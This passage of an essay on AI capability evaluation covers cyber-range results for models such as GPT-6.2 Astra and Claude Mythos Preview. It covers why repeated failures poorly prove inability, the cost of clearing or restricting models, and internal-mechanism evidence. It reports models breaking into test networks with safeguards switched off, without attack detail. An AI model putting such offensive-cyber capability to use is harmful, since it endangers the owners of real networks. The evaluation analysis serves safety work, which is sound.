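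GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

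Sol's failures are good evidence that it seldom or never breaks into this network under these conditions. If it had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the upper bound on its success rate would be 22%. The corresponding lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra is 78%, so chance would explain the difference very poorly. Sol's failures also make the later models' success more informative, because they show that not every recent model could solve the range.

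Sol's failures did not show that it can't hack, since it solved some of Irregular's challenges, including Hard ones. They were poor evidence that the network was secure, because it had weaknesses that its designers had not planted, and the Astra models found a way to exploit them. They also gave little reason to expect a stronger model to fail.

A model can go from never completing a task to always completing it through gradual improvement. An older cyber range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Suppose a model has to get 32 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each. At 90% per step, it finishes about 3% of its runs (0.9³²) and has a 66% chance of failing 12 runs in a row. At 98% per step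 it finishes 52% of runs, and at 99.5% it finishes 85%. Real attackers can recover from mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why testers should record how far each attempt gets.

Even a model's name may be too vague for a claim that the model cannot do something. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones. The newer checkpoint also passed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that every previous model had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim that Mythos Preview could not pass Cooling Tower would therefore have needed to specify the checkpoint.

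Claims about the best available models go out of date even faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its previous estimate. At the newer rate, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months.

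Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's successes therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. But one success proves that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, whereas no number of failures proves that it can't.

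### The cost of each error

A developer that trusts a latent score too much may release a model that can do serious harm. A model with a modest overall score for hacking might be very good at one kind of attack that none of the tests covered. People outside the company would bear much of the harm. If the developer had published the weights, it could not recall the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model even when they can.

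The opposite error is to treat a model's ability on every untested task as unknown. Developers could then never clear any model, because the list of possible tasks is endless. They would have to restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones, and security staff would lose a useful tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Governments would also learn little from a warning that applied to every model.

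Suppose a single successful attack would cause a disaster costing 1,000 times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are then worth paying for if the chance of success is above 0.1%. Sixty failed attempts can't rule out a success rate nearly 50 times that threshold. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 2,995 failures, which would cost about $150,000 at $50 a run, Thesis9's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attempt. That would test one network with one kind of elicitation, and testing 1,000 networks the same way would cost about $150 million.

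Developers therefore have to generalise from the tasks they test to some they don't. A latent score is a reasonable guide where the new task resembles the tested ones and a mistake would do little harm. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, money is better spent on direct tests or on safeguards that don't depend on the model being unable to do the task.

Realists are more likely to make the first error if they believe in a single "hacking ability" and assume that a low score means the model is weak at every kind of attack. But instrumentalists make the same error if they rely on a good forecasting record to predict performance on tasks unlike those in the record.

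### Evidence from inside the model

Neither Anthropic's policy nor Goemans and colleagues' template uses evidence about a model's internal mechanisms to support a claim that the model cannot do something. Anthropic plans to use such evidence to assess how Claude tends to behave, which is a separate question from what Claude can do. The template relies on test scores, human baselines, expert opinion, fine-tuning and trends across models. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but testers still judge the result by the model's scores.

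Internal evidence may be better at refuting claims that a model cannot do something than at supporting them. For example, the model that went from almost never matching brackets correctly to nearly always doing so already had reliable mechanisms for the task, and researchers only had to strengthen them. If researchers found mechanisms for exploiting a computer network's weaknesses in a model that had failed to break into one, its developer would have good reason to try other forms of elicitation. Finding no such mechanisms would be less informative, because the researchers might have looked for the wrong ones.

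To support a claim that a model cannot do a task, researchers would need to identify something that every way of doing the task requires. For making a weapon, this might be knowledge of one particular step. They would then have to show that the model lacks this knowledge, can't work it out and can't get it from the user or the internet.
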